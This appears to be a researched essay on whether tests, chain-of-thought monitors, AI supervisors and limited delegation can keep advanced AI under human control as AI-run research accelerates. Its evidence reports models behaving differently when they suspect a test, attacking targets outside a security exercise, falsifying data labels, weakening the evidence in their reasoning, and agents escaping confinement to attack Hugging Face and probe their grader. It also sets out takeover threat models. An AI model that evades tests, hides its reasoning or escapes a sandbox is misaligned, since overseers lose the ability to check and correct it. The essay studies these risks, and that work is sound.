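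Like the control researchers at Redwood, he therefore considers option control most promising for systems short of superintelligence. He thinks people will probably also need a mature science of motivation control by the time anyone builds a full superintelligence. Partial restrictions could still be worthwhile, because making a rogue plan harder to carry out also makes it less tempting.

Stacking many imperfect checks helps most when they fail independently, which they may not. If four checks each miss one bad action in ten, and their failures are independent, all four will miss only one in 10,000. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that political safeguards such as accountability and the right to contest decisions work as separate checks when rulers and ruled have roughly similar abilities. If the ruler were vastly more capable, he thinks these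 safeguards would start to fail together, because each relies on people's ability to understand what the ruler is doing. Rost is writing about a superintelligence with a role in government, but stacked checks inside an AI company need the same independence. If four reviewers all find a plan incomprehensible, they provide little more protection than one reviewer would.

### Tests that the model recognises

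Checks can weaken before AI reaches superintelligence. By late 2026, two checks that developers commonly rely on had become less dependable: testing a model before release, and reading its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers or acts.

A test is informative only if a model behaves the same way when it isn't being tested. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, therefore makes results harder to interpret. OpenAI estimated GPT-6 Astra's evaluation awareness by re-running about 54,000 of its employees' past coding tasks in a simulation. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% in the original records, which came from a mixture of models.

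Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, found much higher rates in its own scenarios. Astra expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at the second-highest reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5, an older model. Astra's rate was 50.6% at the highest setting. In one of these scenarios, Astra also behaved much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Apollo had only three days for its tests, and it concluded that because Astra expressed awareness of being evaluated so often, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment.

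Awareness of being tested can also make bad results hard to interpret. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra difficult security exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions more explicitly forbade using the internet, Astra did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, and AISI could not yet say how far this influenced its behavior. If Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that the targets are fake, the result is much less alarming. But AISI also pointed to earlier incidents in which other companies' models had wrongly called parts of their surroundings simulated before acting outside their limits.

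OpenAI tried to remove the effect of test awareness by excluding every case in which either model mentioned a possible test. Astra still received about 57% fewer serious misconduct flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. This is evidence that awareness doesn't explain the whole improvement, though a model could have recognised a test without mentioning it.

Later models seem to have the same tendency. According to *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a report in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, OpenAI examined six models in November. Depending on the model, they wrote that they suspected a test in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one evaluation, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of episodes of real use. The second range suggests that models mistake real use for a test fairly often, but the difference between the ranges is large enough to worry anyone who expects behaviour in a test to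 carry over to real use.

### Reasoning that is harder to read

Monitoring a model's chain of thought could make up for some of this, since it may reveal why the model did something when its actions don't. That would be especially valuable for catching deliberately poor research, which is hard to identify from results. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) described such monitoring as a promising but imperfect opportunity that might prove fragile, and urged developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

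As recently as March 2026, test results were encouraging. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* announced a test of whether models can follow instructions about how to write their reasoning, such as avoiding a certain word. A low score is reassuring because a model that can't shape its reasoning on request probably can't disguise it either. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives a score of 0.3% for GPT-5.4 Thinking on chains 10,000 characters long. One older model, told not to write "XOR", noticed that it had used the word and then used it four more times.

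Six months later, OpenAI reported that Astra succeeded in 60.9% of cases with chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). At that length, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 16.1% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 1.7%. The March score isn't directly comparable, since longer chains are harder to control. In the March study, reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes, made models much worse at controlling their reasoning. But Astra got better at it during this kind of training, and OpenAI was still investigating why.

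Astra's reasoning was also less informative when nobody had asked it to hide anything. It tended to write less and often left out or weakened the evidence a monitor needed. OpenAI found that the gap with GPT-5.6 Sol mostly narrowed when Astra wrote more, though it remained in a few tests. Astra could also do far more without writing any reasoning, which leaves a monitor with only its actions to judge.

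The same results are partly reassuring. Monitors with access only to actions did better with Astra than with its predecessor, although part of that gain came from quirks of the tests. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning needed for a hard task inside unrelated text. When researchers told Astra to carry out sabotage secretly, a specialised monitor with access to everything, tuned to miss as little as possible, caught nearly all the attempts. OpenAI's ordinary monitoring system sometimes failed to give such cases its highest priority. Because Astra was following instructions to evade detection, these tests measure what it can do rather than what it is inclined to do.

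Astra doesn't look like an isolated case. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, studied how well models can control their written reasoning and what they can do without it. These are imperfect stand-ins for how easily a monitor can catch misconduct, but the researchers concluded that together they suggest models are becoming harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) likewise reported that several of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening in the models AISI tested before release.

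One British result suggests that using a more capable monitor doesn't automatically close the gap. Exame reports that AISI had a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, look for violations that GPT-6 Astra had committed in a simulation. The newer model missed 19% of them when it saw only the record of actions, and 51% when it could also read the full reasoning. The published account gives neither the number of cases nor an explanation, so the figures may not hold elsewhere, and other researchers have found situations in which the reasoning helps a monitor. A plausible justification may have persuaded the monitor, as it might persuade a person. AISI also warns that models from the same family may share blind spots, which would undermine the independence that stacked checks need.

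OpenAI has responded by relying more on the model's own aims. Its *Safety overview* (2026) calls alignment "the primary lever" against misbehaviour by its models and monitoring an additional layer of protection. A company has an obvious interest in taking this view when it releases a model it can monitor less well than the last one. OpenAI's evidence that Astra is better aligned also comes largely from tests and monitors, so anything that makes those less reliable weakens the case that Astra is aligned as well as the case that OpenAI can control it.

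## How AI-run research shortens the time available

When tests and monitors stop working, developers can build harder tests and better monitors only if they have time before the next model arrives. AI systems do a growing part of the research behind that model, which may bring it sooner. Everyone who has to learn how a model behaves would then have less time to do so before a more capable one replaced it.

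### How the feedback loop works

If an AI system can write the code for experiments, run them and sort the results, its developer gets through more experiments each month and builds a better system sooner. That system then does more of the next round of research. In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement, AI systems design and build their own more capable successors with little or no human work. This feedback loop starts well before that, as soon as AI speeds up a step that was holding researchers back.

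Diminishing returns work against the loop. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each further gain takes more effort. How quickly this happens is measured by r, the number of times the capability of AI software doubles when the total research effort ever put into it doubles. "Software" here means algorithms and training methods, so r excludes gains from buying more chips.

If r is 1.2, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/1.2), or about 1.78, for capability to double once. The next doubling then needs 1.78 times as much new work as the last one did. But suppose AI does all the research, and research goes twice as fast when capability doubles. The next doubling will then take 1.78/2, or 0.89, times as long. In general:

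(length of next doubling) / (length of last doubling) = 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Fifth doubling, if the first takes 12 months | All five doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 24 months | 87 months |
| 1 | 1.00 | 12 months | 60 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 7.6 months | 48 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 3 months | 34 months |

Small differences in r around 1 determine whether progress speeds up or slows down. Taken literally, any constant r above 1 would give infinite capability in a finite time (just over nine years in the row for 1.2). Since that can't happen, r must eventually fall or something else must hold the research back.

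Computing power is an obvious possible bottleneck, because even an AI with many good ideas needs chips to test them. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has described a future in which the pace of progress depends almost entirely on available computing power. If r is 1.2 in the formula, research has to go at least 78% faster after each doubling for the loop to keep accelerating. If a shortage of chips held the increase to 50%, each doubling would take about 19% longer than the one before.

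Developers are buying more chips, but data centres take years to build. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Only $70.7 billion of that is due in the year to September 2027, and much of the rest extends through 2045.

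People are the other constraint as long as they do part of the work. If AI makes half of a research project twelve times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times as fast. Large gains on particular tasks can therefore produce a much smaller gain in overall progress, which matters when interpreting the figures that AI companies published in 2026.

### How much of the research AI does

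In June 2026, Anthropic said that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into its systems. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the share was in the low single digits before the company released its coding tool, Claude Code, in early 2025. Fortune (2026) adds that engineers were shipping roughly eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025.

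Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much research. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and assesses their risks, still argued that the figure implies a large gain. Using standard economic models, he calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. He had to assume that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, which is doubtful if Claude writes longer programs than a person would. He presents the conclusion as his own opinion and says that others at METR disagree.

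Anthropic published a broader measure in September. ABC News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (2026) reports that Claude was "leading" 26% of the company's model research and development in August, up from none in February. Leading a task means completing most of it from a general instruction, under human supervision. Claude could do large parts of about 90% of the work under close human direction, but it wasn't yet working completely autonomously.

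These percentages measure who does the work, not how quickly it leads to better models. A translation agency that uses a machine for nine-tenths of its first drafts is not necessarily ten times as fast, because its translators may spend most of the time they save correcting those drafts. But an agency whose staff still approve every page may be working much faster than before.

In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model estimated on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier with a model called Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. But people are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February case that the risks from automated research were low and concluded that the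 evidence didn't adequately support it, partly because a staff survey had a small sample and badly framed questions. METR also noted that its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. The later polls probably share some of these faults, so the twelvefold estimate suggests that staff noticed a large change but doesn't reliably measure it.

Anthropic also had commercial reasons to publicise dramatic figures. It made its June announcement days after confidentially filing to sell shares to the public, and Stokel-Walker reports that sceptics saw such warnings as a business strategy. An outside measurement of progress would be more convincing than a company's account of who writes its code.

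### Whether progress has doubled in speed

METR attempted such a measurement by examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff over 11 weeks, and published its results on 5 November 2026. Its main evidence came from an index that combines models' scores on many tests. Since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models had risen at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that, overall, METR judged the speed-up to be about twofold, though it thought anything from 1.3 to 3 times possible.

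METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but METR didn't think these could explain why it had lasted. Its best guess was that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times the old rate without that help.

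The result depends partly on models that the public has never used. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October, and METR included their scores. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the internal models rule out a single jump with no lasting change in the rate, though he concedes that someone who looked only at released models could make a case for one. If he is right, outsiders who track public releases will tend to notice an acceleration months late.

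The finding also surprised people who might have been expected to predict it. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, says that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. This makes it less likely that METR's expectations biased the result.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it. Anthropic said it made the redactions to avoid speeding up other developers. That may be sensible, but readers have to take the 80% estimate largely on trust. The index also covers tasks that are easy to score,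 and progress on these may not carry over to harder judgements, such as which research to pursue.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted many of METR's conclusions. In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say by exactly how much. People with access to the data therefore disagree mostly about the size of the effect, and hardly any of them seem to think it is zero.

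The speed-up METR found may still have a temporary cause. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from earlier in 2026, examined the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they take a person. This length was growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. The post attributed the faster growth to reinforcement learning, to which developers had been devoting a rapidly growing share of their computing power. Because that share can't grow forever, the post predicted a return to the slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It was explaining an earlier speed-up, but one-off changes of this kind could have contributed to both.

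Even if METR is right, we can't infer r from a doubled pace. A company that doubled its number of good researchers would also speed up, but it would then continue at the new pace without accelerating further. The loop in the formula requires each improvement to speed up the next. METR did report that AI's contribution was growing, and it saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress. However, Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which would help most in judging whether the acceleration can sustain itself.

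METR also found that people still directed the research and used AI mostly as an assistant, although it saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. If people remain essential for those contributions, they could slow the whole process even when AI does everything else almost instantly.

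Forecasts of when AI research will no longer need people vary. In an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a more than 60% chance that a model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation from METR's report puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he says the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear. OpenAI hopes to have an AI researcher that can advance both deep learning and alignment by March 2028.

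### Anthropic's threshold

The factor of two matters to Anthropic because its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for developing powerful models, ties extra safety measures to it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic reaches the threshold if one of its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects two years' progress at the baseline rate in a single year. In the second case, AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

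This is a doubling of progress, not of researchers' productivity. Kwa's estimate could therefore be correct without Anthropic having reached the threshold.

In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. It was less definite with METR. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

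In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. Ajeya Cotra, whose METR colleagues carried out the investigation, read the later report on October as showing that Anthropic had already crossed it.

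The estimate is too uncertain to distinguish progress at 1.97 times a company's old rate from progress at twice that rate. The company would have practically the same amount of time for safety work at either rate, so the dispute is mainly about whether a rule applies.

Anthropic then changed its position in the prospectus for its share offering, a document that describes a company's business and risks for investors. The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* dates the first public version to 26 October and the first amendment to 2 November. In the first version, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. In the amendment, it admitted that this had already occurred and added that it might "imminently" meet the threshold.

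On 10 November, in a second amendment, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had released Claude Mythos 5.2 with a safety report saying that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the report assessed a single model while the amendment concerned the direction of the company's research, and neither implies that Claude can build its successor alone.

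Test scores arrive after the research that produced them, so a company that waits for a clear trend will act late. A declaration based on expectations can avoid this delay, but outsiders can't easily check the expectations. Zinner points out that Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

Anthropic also told investors that AI might improve its models faster than the company could develop, test and introduce suitable safety measures. It did not expect to be able to safely use Claude to design and build new frontier models without meaningful human oversight or understanding, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, a summary of TechCrunch's reporting. It was considering a change to its policy to keep people in control of the process. Expecting something to be unsafe is weaker than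 promising not to do it, and Anthropic had commercial reasons not to promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the October version as making recursive self-improvement the core of the business plan, with Anthropic claiming that it would lose to rivals without it.

A prospectus is not neutral evidence, because companies list remote dangers to protect themselves from lawsuits, and a warning that a product may soon improve itself can also attract investors. The company's admission that it missed past accelerations is harder to explain as promotion, since it makes the company seem less in control of its own research. The admission also bears most directly on safety, because a team that doesn't know how fast models are improving can't know how long it has to test them.

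### What is left for testing and repair

Suppose the time a developer needs to produce a new generation of models halves, from six months to three. If a thorough safety assessment still takes two months, the time left to fix the problems it finds before the next generation arrives falls by three-quarters, from four months to one.

EleutherAI estimates that repairs halve known kinds of misbehaviour about every four months. At that speed, such misbehaviour would fall by about 65% over a six-month generation but only about 40% over a three-month one. With shorter generations, each new one would therefore start from a less thoroughly repaired predecessor and might inherit some of its faults.

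AI could also speed up assessments and repairs, but some of that work is hard to shorten. Rare faults may appear only after months of real use. Outside reviewers need time to get access, interview people and argue about what the evidence means. If the pace of research doubled just after a safety team began a nine-month project, the field would make 18 months' worth of progress at the old rate before the team finished. The team might then find that it had studied a kind of model nobody used any more.

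Testing a model before its public release may also come too late. A developer can use a new model for research as soon as training ends, and most of Anthropic's recent acceleration came from systems it had not released. To keep unsafe models out of this research, a developer would have to test them before its own researchers started relying on them, but every week of testing at that stage also delays the next model.

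METR's conclusion that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk appeared in early November, just over 16 weeks later. By then, Anthropic had finished training at least two newer models.

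## Whether other safeguards could take the place of human control

People who can no longer supervise an AI system might protect themselves by having other AI systems supervise it, entrusting less to it, or preparing the rest of the world for its failures. If any of these worked well enough, alignment would not be the only safeguard left. Bank depositors have similar protections. Few could audit their own bank, but they rely on auditors, keep some of their savings elsewhere, and have insurance in case the bank fails, so their money doesn't depend entirely on the bankers' honesty.

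### AI systems that supervise AI systems

An AI monitor can read as fast as another system writes, and a developer can run as many copies as it can afford. AI supervision therefore avoids the delays and shortage of reviewers that limit human supervision.

Jan Leike describes the simplest arrangement in *Should we control AI instead of aligning it?*. A less capable but more trusted model rates how suspicious each of the stronger model's outputs is, from 0 to 1. If the score is too high, the developer discards the output or raises an alarm. Many AI companies already run similar programs to catch users who ask for harmful help. These are also usually weaker than the models they monitor, but companies choose them because they are cheap, not because they are more trustworthy.

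When people use one AI to supervise another, they have to ask whether the supervisor is aligned instead of whether the agent is. A city that sets up an inspectorate to catch corrupt police officers has a similar problem, because the inspectors may be corrupt too, and so may a second inspectorate set up to watch them. The chain of supervisors has to end with a system that people have some independent reason to trust.

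A weaker model may be able to serve as the monitor, because people can still test it thoroughly and it may be too limited to deceive them. It also has to recognize misconduct, which it can do even in a much more capable agent if the signs are obvious. It might notice an agent breaking into a system that the agent has no reason to enter, but miss research that is subtly worse than it should be. The games of Engels and colleagues suggest that such failures become more common as the capability gap widens.

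Developers can also limit an untrusted model's output to what a monitor can check. Leike mentions using the untrusted model only where they can reliably evaluate its output, or having a trusted model rewrite that output. Both methods make the stronger model less useful. A rewrite by a weaker model, for example, may lose whatever is beyond that model's abilities. Control researchers make a suitably limited claim for such measures. In a passage quoted in *The Case Against AI Control Research*, they write that companies need no fundamental breakthroughs to control "early transformatively useful AIs", which are far less capable than superintelligence.

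Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works on AI safety at OpenAI, thinks detecting misconduct matters more than preventing it. His essay *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* (2025) repeats a colleague's remark that alarms, not locks, keep houses from being burgled. A persistent user has to get past a model's refusal only once, but has to escape detection every time. Barak was mainly discussing people who misuse AI, but he added in the comments under the essay that some detection would always be necessary if a fraction of AI systems were misaligned. Detection still depends on a response that arrives before the damage is done.

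Barak would also reserve a fixed and sufficiently high share of computing power for safety research, monitoring and countermeasures. He thinks monitoring might need more computing power than the work being monitored. With a fixed share, a company that used ten times as much computing power would also have ten times as much for monitoring, whereas it could hardly increase its human reviewers tenfold. The company still wouldn't know whether the monitors were interpreting the material correctly.

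### Barak's plan for keeping people in control

Barak combined these ideas in a late-2026 post on keeping human control, which Mowshowitz has summarised and criticised. In Barak's account, AI monitoring would help people stay in charge of their systems, while aligned AIs would stay ahead of misaligned ones and use their lead to keep them too weak to endanger the world.

In a 2025 essay, Barak explains why he thinks people could survive some misaligned AI, even a superintelligence. He calls Kim Jong Un probably one of the most misaligned people who ever lived and notes that humanity has survived even though North Korea has an estimated arsenal of more than 50 nuclear bombs. An obvious reason is that other countries are far more powerful than North Korea. By analogy, the most capable AI systems, or most of the computing power, would have to be on people's side.

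The plan therefore still requires alignment, but the requirement is less strict. A few misaligned systems need not be fatal if the aligned ones are stronger and don't collude with them. In *All Watched Over* (2026), on the blog Windows on Theory, Barak also argues that no one party, including the AI itself, should have a monopoly on intelligence, and that a model's good character can't replace democratic checks and balances.

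Barak doesn't claim that developers are on course to achieve this. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), he wrote that models were becoming more aligned as they became more capable, but not enough to match the higher stakes. If a new model misbehaved half as often as the last one but each failure did four times as much damage, the expected damage would still double. According to Mowshowitz, Barak thinks people would quickly lose control on the current path. Barak's plan would need a cap on the rate of progress, and he doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

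Mowshowitz calls Barak's post excellent for its type, but objects that it amounts to improving present methods bit by bit and hoping for the best. This undersells Barak's goal a little, since a lasting lead for aligned systems would make the world safer even if some developers failed. But Mowshowitz is right about the means, because Barak hasn't shown how anyone would get or keep the lead his plan needs.

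### Delegating less

Timothy Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, questions whether people have to hand over so much power. In *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, he argues that AI agents can do routine work while people make the higher-level decisions. Organisations already supervise employees whose motives they can't be sure of, and he expects many of the same methods to work on AI.

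Lee doesn't recommend having a person approve every step. When he tried Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, it kept asking permission to run commands whose purpose he often didn't understand, and he soon gave it blanket permission for many of them. He found that limiting the agent to the files in its working folder was a more useful protection. Security specialists call this the principle of least privilege, and it is why a new employee may get a key to one office but not to the whole building.

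Lee thinks this principle is easier to apply to AI than to people. An employee does many kinds of work in a week and needs access for all of them. A company can create a separate copy of an agent for each task, confine it to a virtual computer holding only what the task requires, and delete it afterwards. Nobody has to watch the agent while it works, so its speed matters much less.

People still have to review the result before they use it. Software companies run automatic tests, have an experienced programmer read the new code, and keep old versions so that they can undo a change. They may also release the new code to 1% of users first. A hospital system might spend months on these checks, while a games start-up might skip some of them. Lee expects coding agents to make testing cheaper and leave programmers more time for reviews.

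Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* proposes a related design for systems that have to do more than routine work. Developers would combine ordinary software with several AI components, none of which would come close to human-level general intelligence. People could monitor the connections between the components even if they didn't understand what happened inside each one. This might keep a capable system controllable, but developers would have to accept the design even if a single, more general model performed better.

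Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader argument for limited delegation in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which had enormous effects, rather than to a separate species. They argue that AI is a tool people can and should keep control of, and that this doesn't require drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

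One of Lee's readers replied that a sandbox, a confined environment for running software, works only if the AI can't hack its way out. Similarly, human approval works only if the AI can't persuade people to approve its plans. It might not have to lie to do this, because if its first 200 plans have all turned out very well, hardly anyone will study the 201st closely.

The July attack on Hugging Face showed that escape from confinement is a practical problem. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI agents got access to the internet and attacked Hugging Face to find out how an evaluation was grading them. The attack shows that one company's confinement failed against the AI systems of 2026. A better-built sandbox might well have held those systems, but there is less reason to be confident that one would hold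 much more capable systems.

Narayanan (2026) said in a July keynote lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, that he wasn't losing sleep over recursive self-improvement. But he also called the normal-technology framework correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity". A sudden acceleration of AI-run research is an obvious candidate for one. The framework is therefore more an argument that very fast progress is unlikely than that people could keep control if it happened.

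### The price of keeping people involved

Even if limited delegation is technically possible, organisations might not stick to it. In a 2024 paper that Lee quotes, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers warned that companies, governments and militaries might have to "cut back on expensive human verification" or lose to competitors. Lee calls this a failure of imagination, because organisations can supervise AI and still benefit from it.

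The cost of checking work could make it difficult for other safeguards to take the place of human control. Suppose a piece of work costs £1,000 and checking it costs another £100. The check is about 9% of the bill, and most clients would pay for it. If an AI system then does the work for £10 while the check still costs £100, the check is about 91% of the bill. A competitor that skipped the check could charge less than a tenth as much.

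*The Silent Consensus*, a November 2026 essay by Dean Ball that OpenAI published as his personal view, extends this reasoning to whole companies. If an AI-run firm does better than its competitors and human involvement only slows it down, its managers and owners have a strong incentive to stop intervening. If this happened throughout the economy, people could lose control of commerce without any AI system seizing it. The OpenAI co-founder John Schulman makes a similar point in his talk *Keeping Humans in the Loop*. He expects the incentive to exist even if developers solve alignment, since AI-run companies could make decisions faster.

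One of Lee's readers doubted that people would drop out of decision-making. He noted that the share of workers in managerial roles has grown as technology has improved, and said that a person will always be responsible at some level unless AI agents get property rights. But an owner can remain legally responsible for a company without making any of its decisions, which is what worries Ball.

Competitors don't always abandon safeguards to get ahead. Airlines don't usually skip safety inspections to undercut each other, because regulators would ground their aircraft and a crash could ruin them. Limited delegation to AI could last in a similar way if every competitor has to follow the same rules and somebody enforces them. It would be much harder to maintain between rival armies, which have no common regulator and may fear that the other side has already stopped waiting for human approval.

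In Astral Codex Ten's *Against Against Handover*, Scott Alexander argues that people need not resist handing decisions to AIs, since aligned AIs in positions of control might serve human interests well. He regards the state as a provider of services, and people already automate other services when machines do them better. He also thinks human control could become more dangerous, because a would-be tyrant now needs workers and soldiers to cooperate, and AI may replace both.

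Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls turning over governance to AI "a terrible idea" in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces. He says people should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for the sake of efficiency, whether the ruler is an autocrat or an AI. He is more open to AI doing particular jobs on its own, such as driving a car or designing a drug. Whether or not he is right, handing over governance couldn't replace alignment as a safeguard, because people would have given up their means of correcting an AI that turned out to have the wrong aims.

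### Defences in the wider world

Society could instead assume that some AI systems will misbehave, and prepare by making itself harder to damage and quicker to recover. AI can help with this. In *The Silent Consensus*, Ball describes a series of disclosures, which some people called "Black October", that frontier AI systems had found serious faults in software at the core of the internet. Defenders were hurrying to repair these faults before attackers could use them. Ball expects the same race to recur with other capabilities useful for both attack and defence.

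Finding a fault is often quicker than fixing it. Barak gives the example of MD5, a method of making digital fingerprints of data. Researchers knew of weaknesses in it in 1996, practical attacks appeared in 2004, and many systems still used it in 2020. He also points out that better ways of finding software faults are of little use unless somebody has already built a system for sending out secure updates.

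The security expert Schneier (2026) expects AI to find a large number of weaknesses in other systems of rules, because people designed them around the pace of human thought. A company can sometimes repair its software overnight, but a legislature may take years to close a loophole, and lobbyists may prevent it from doing so.

Zack Korman, a cybersecurity entrepreneur, expects security failures to give people plenty of opportunities to learn, fight back and, if necessary, stop the development of dangerous systems. He made this case in October 2026 in a debate with Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates. In 2016 Korman had worried about human extinction from AI, but he had since changed his mind. "Bad things can happen without it being extinction", he said. He suggested that if OpenAI lost control of a system, another company might raise the alarm and the government could destroy the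 data centre.

Korman runs a company that uses AI to monitor AI agents, so he has a commercial interest in the idea that such defences work. But the history of other technologies partly supports him. As Barak notes, commercial aviation now has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, and its death rate per distance travelled took 50 years to fall about a hundredfold. Investigators could learn from each crash because it did not harm them or the rest of the world.

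Korman therefore has to assume that the first serious AI failure will be visible and small enough to recover from, and that somebody will be able and willing to act on it before a worse one follows. The Hugging Face attack fits these assumptions fairly well, since the victim detected it, the attacking agents did limited damage and outsiders investigated. The entry into Australia's Medicare portal fits them less well, because nobody knew about it for weeks and so nobody could learn from it during that time.

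Small failures are most likely to come before large ones if AI becomes more capable gradually. If it improves in a jump, the next system to fail could be far more capable than the last one that did. A scheming system would also have a reason to avoid small, visible failures and wait until it could succeed, as Bostrom warned. A period without incidents might then mean either that systems had become safer or that they had become more careful not to fail visibly.

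Paul Christiano, who leads the Alignment Research Center, doesn't think people can count on being able to recover from a first failure. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), a set of lectures given that November, he says the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. The main differences, he says, were that the agents didn't see people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. He thinks a large group of AI models that had escaped human control might try to bring down a government as early as 2027, and might succeed. He also thinks such a group could be hard to shut down because it might have advantages in hacking, persuasion, robotics and new weapons.

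Korman thinks people could easily defeat a "country of Einsteins" in a data centre. Shapira thinks a billion such minds running at ten times human speed could take over the world, and he doesn't see who would be able to press the stop button. No experiment has settled which of them is right. Korman's case is convincing for systems that can cause serious trouble but still need infrastructure that people control. He would need a separate argument for systems that could defend that infrastructure or do without it.

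### Why control and alignment may both be necessary

Leike argues that developers should not control AI instead of aligning it. He accepts monitoring as an extra safeguard in case models are less aligned than their developers believe, since it is cheap and has almost no disadvantages. He is much more doubtful about using models that developers know are not aligned enough and relying on control to keep them safe.

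Leike's main reason is that developers can't easily tell how much safety control measures add. They can have a test team train a model to get past the measures, but the team may overlook a strategy or fail to draw out everything the model can do. If the team underestimates the model, the measures will seem safer than they are. Leike also thinks it is unclear whether control will work on superhuman models, so he would rather developers "build something that you can actually trust".

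One reader agreed about the long term but replied that companies may build powerful AI whether or not anyone has solved alignment, and will then need control to get useful safety work out of it. The reader suggested giving the model under test more advantages than it would have in practice, as engineers test a bridge with more weight than it will normally carry. If the control measures still hold, developers have some margin for error. But that margin shrinks as models become more capable, and developers who don't know the model's full abilities can't say exactly how large it was.

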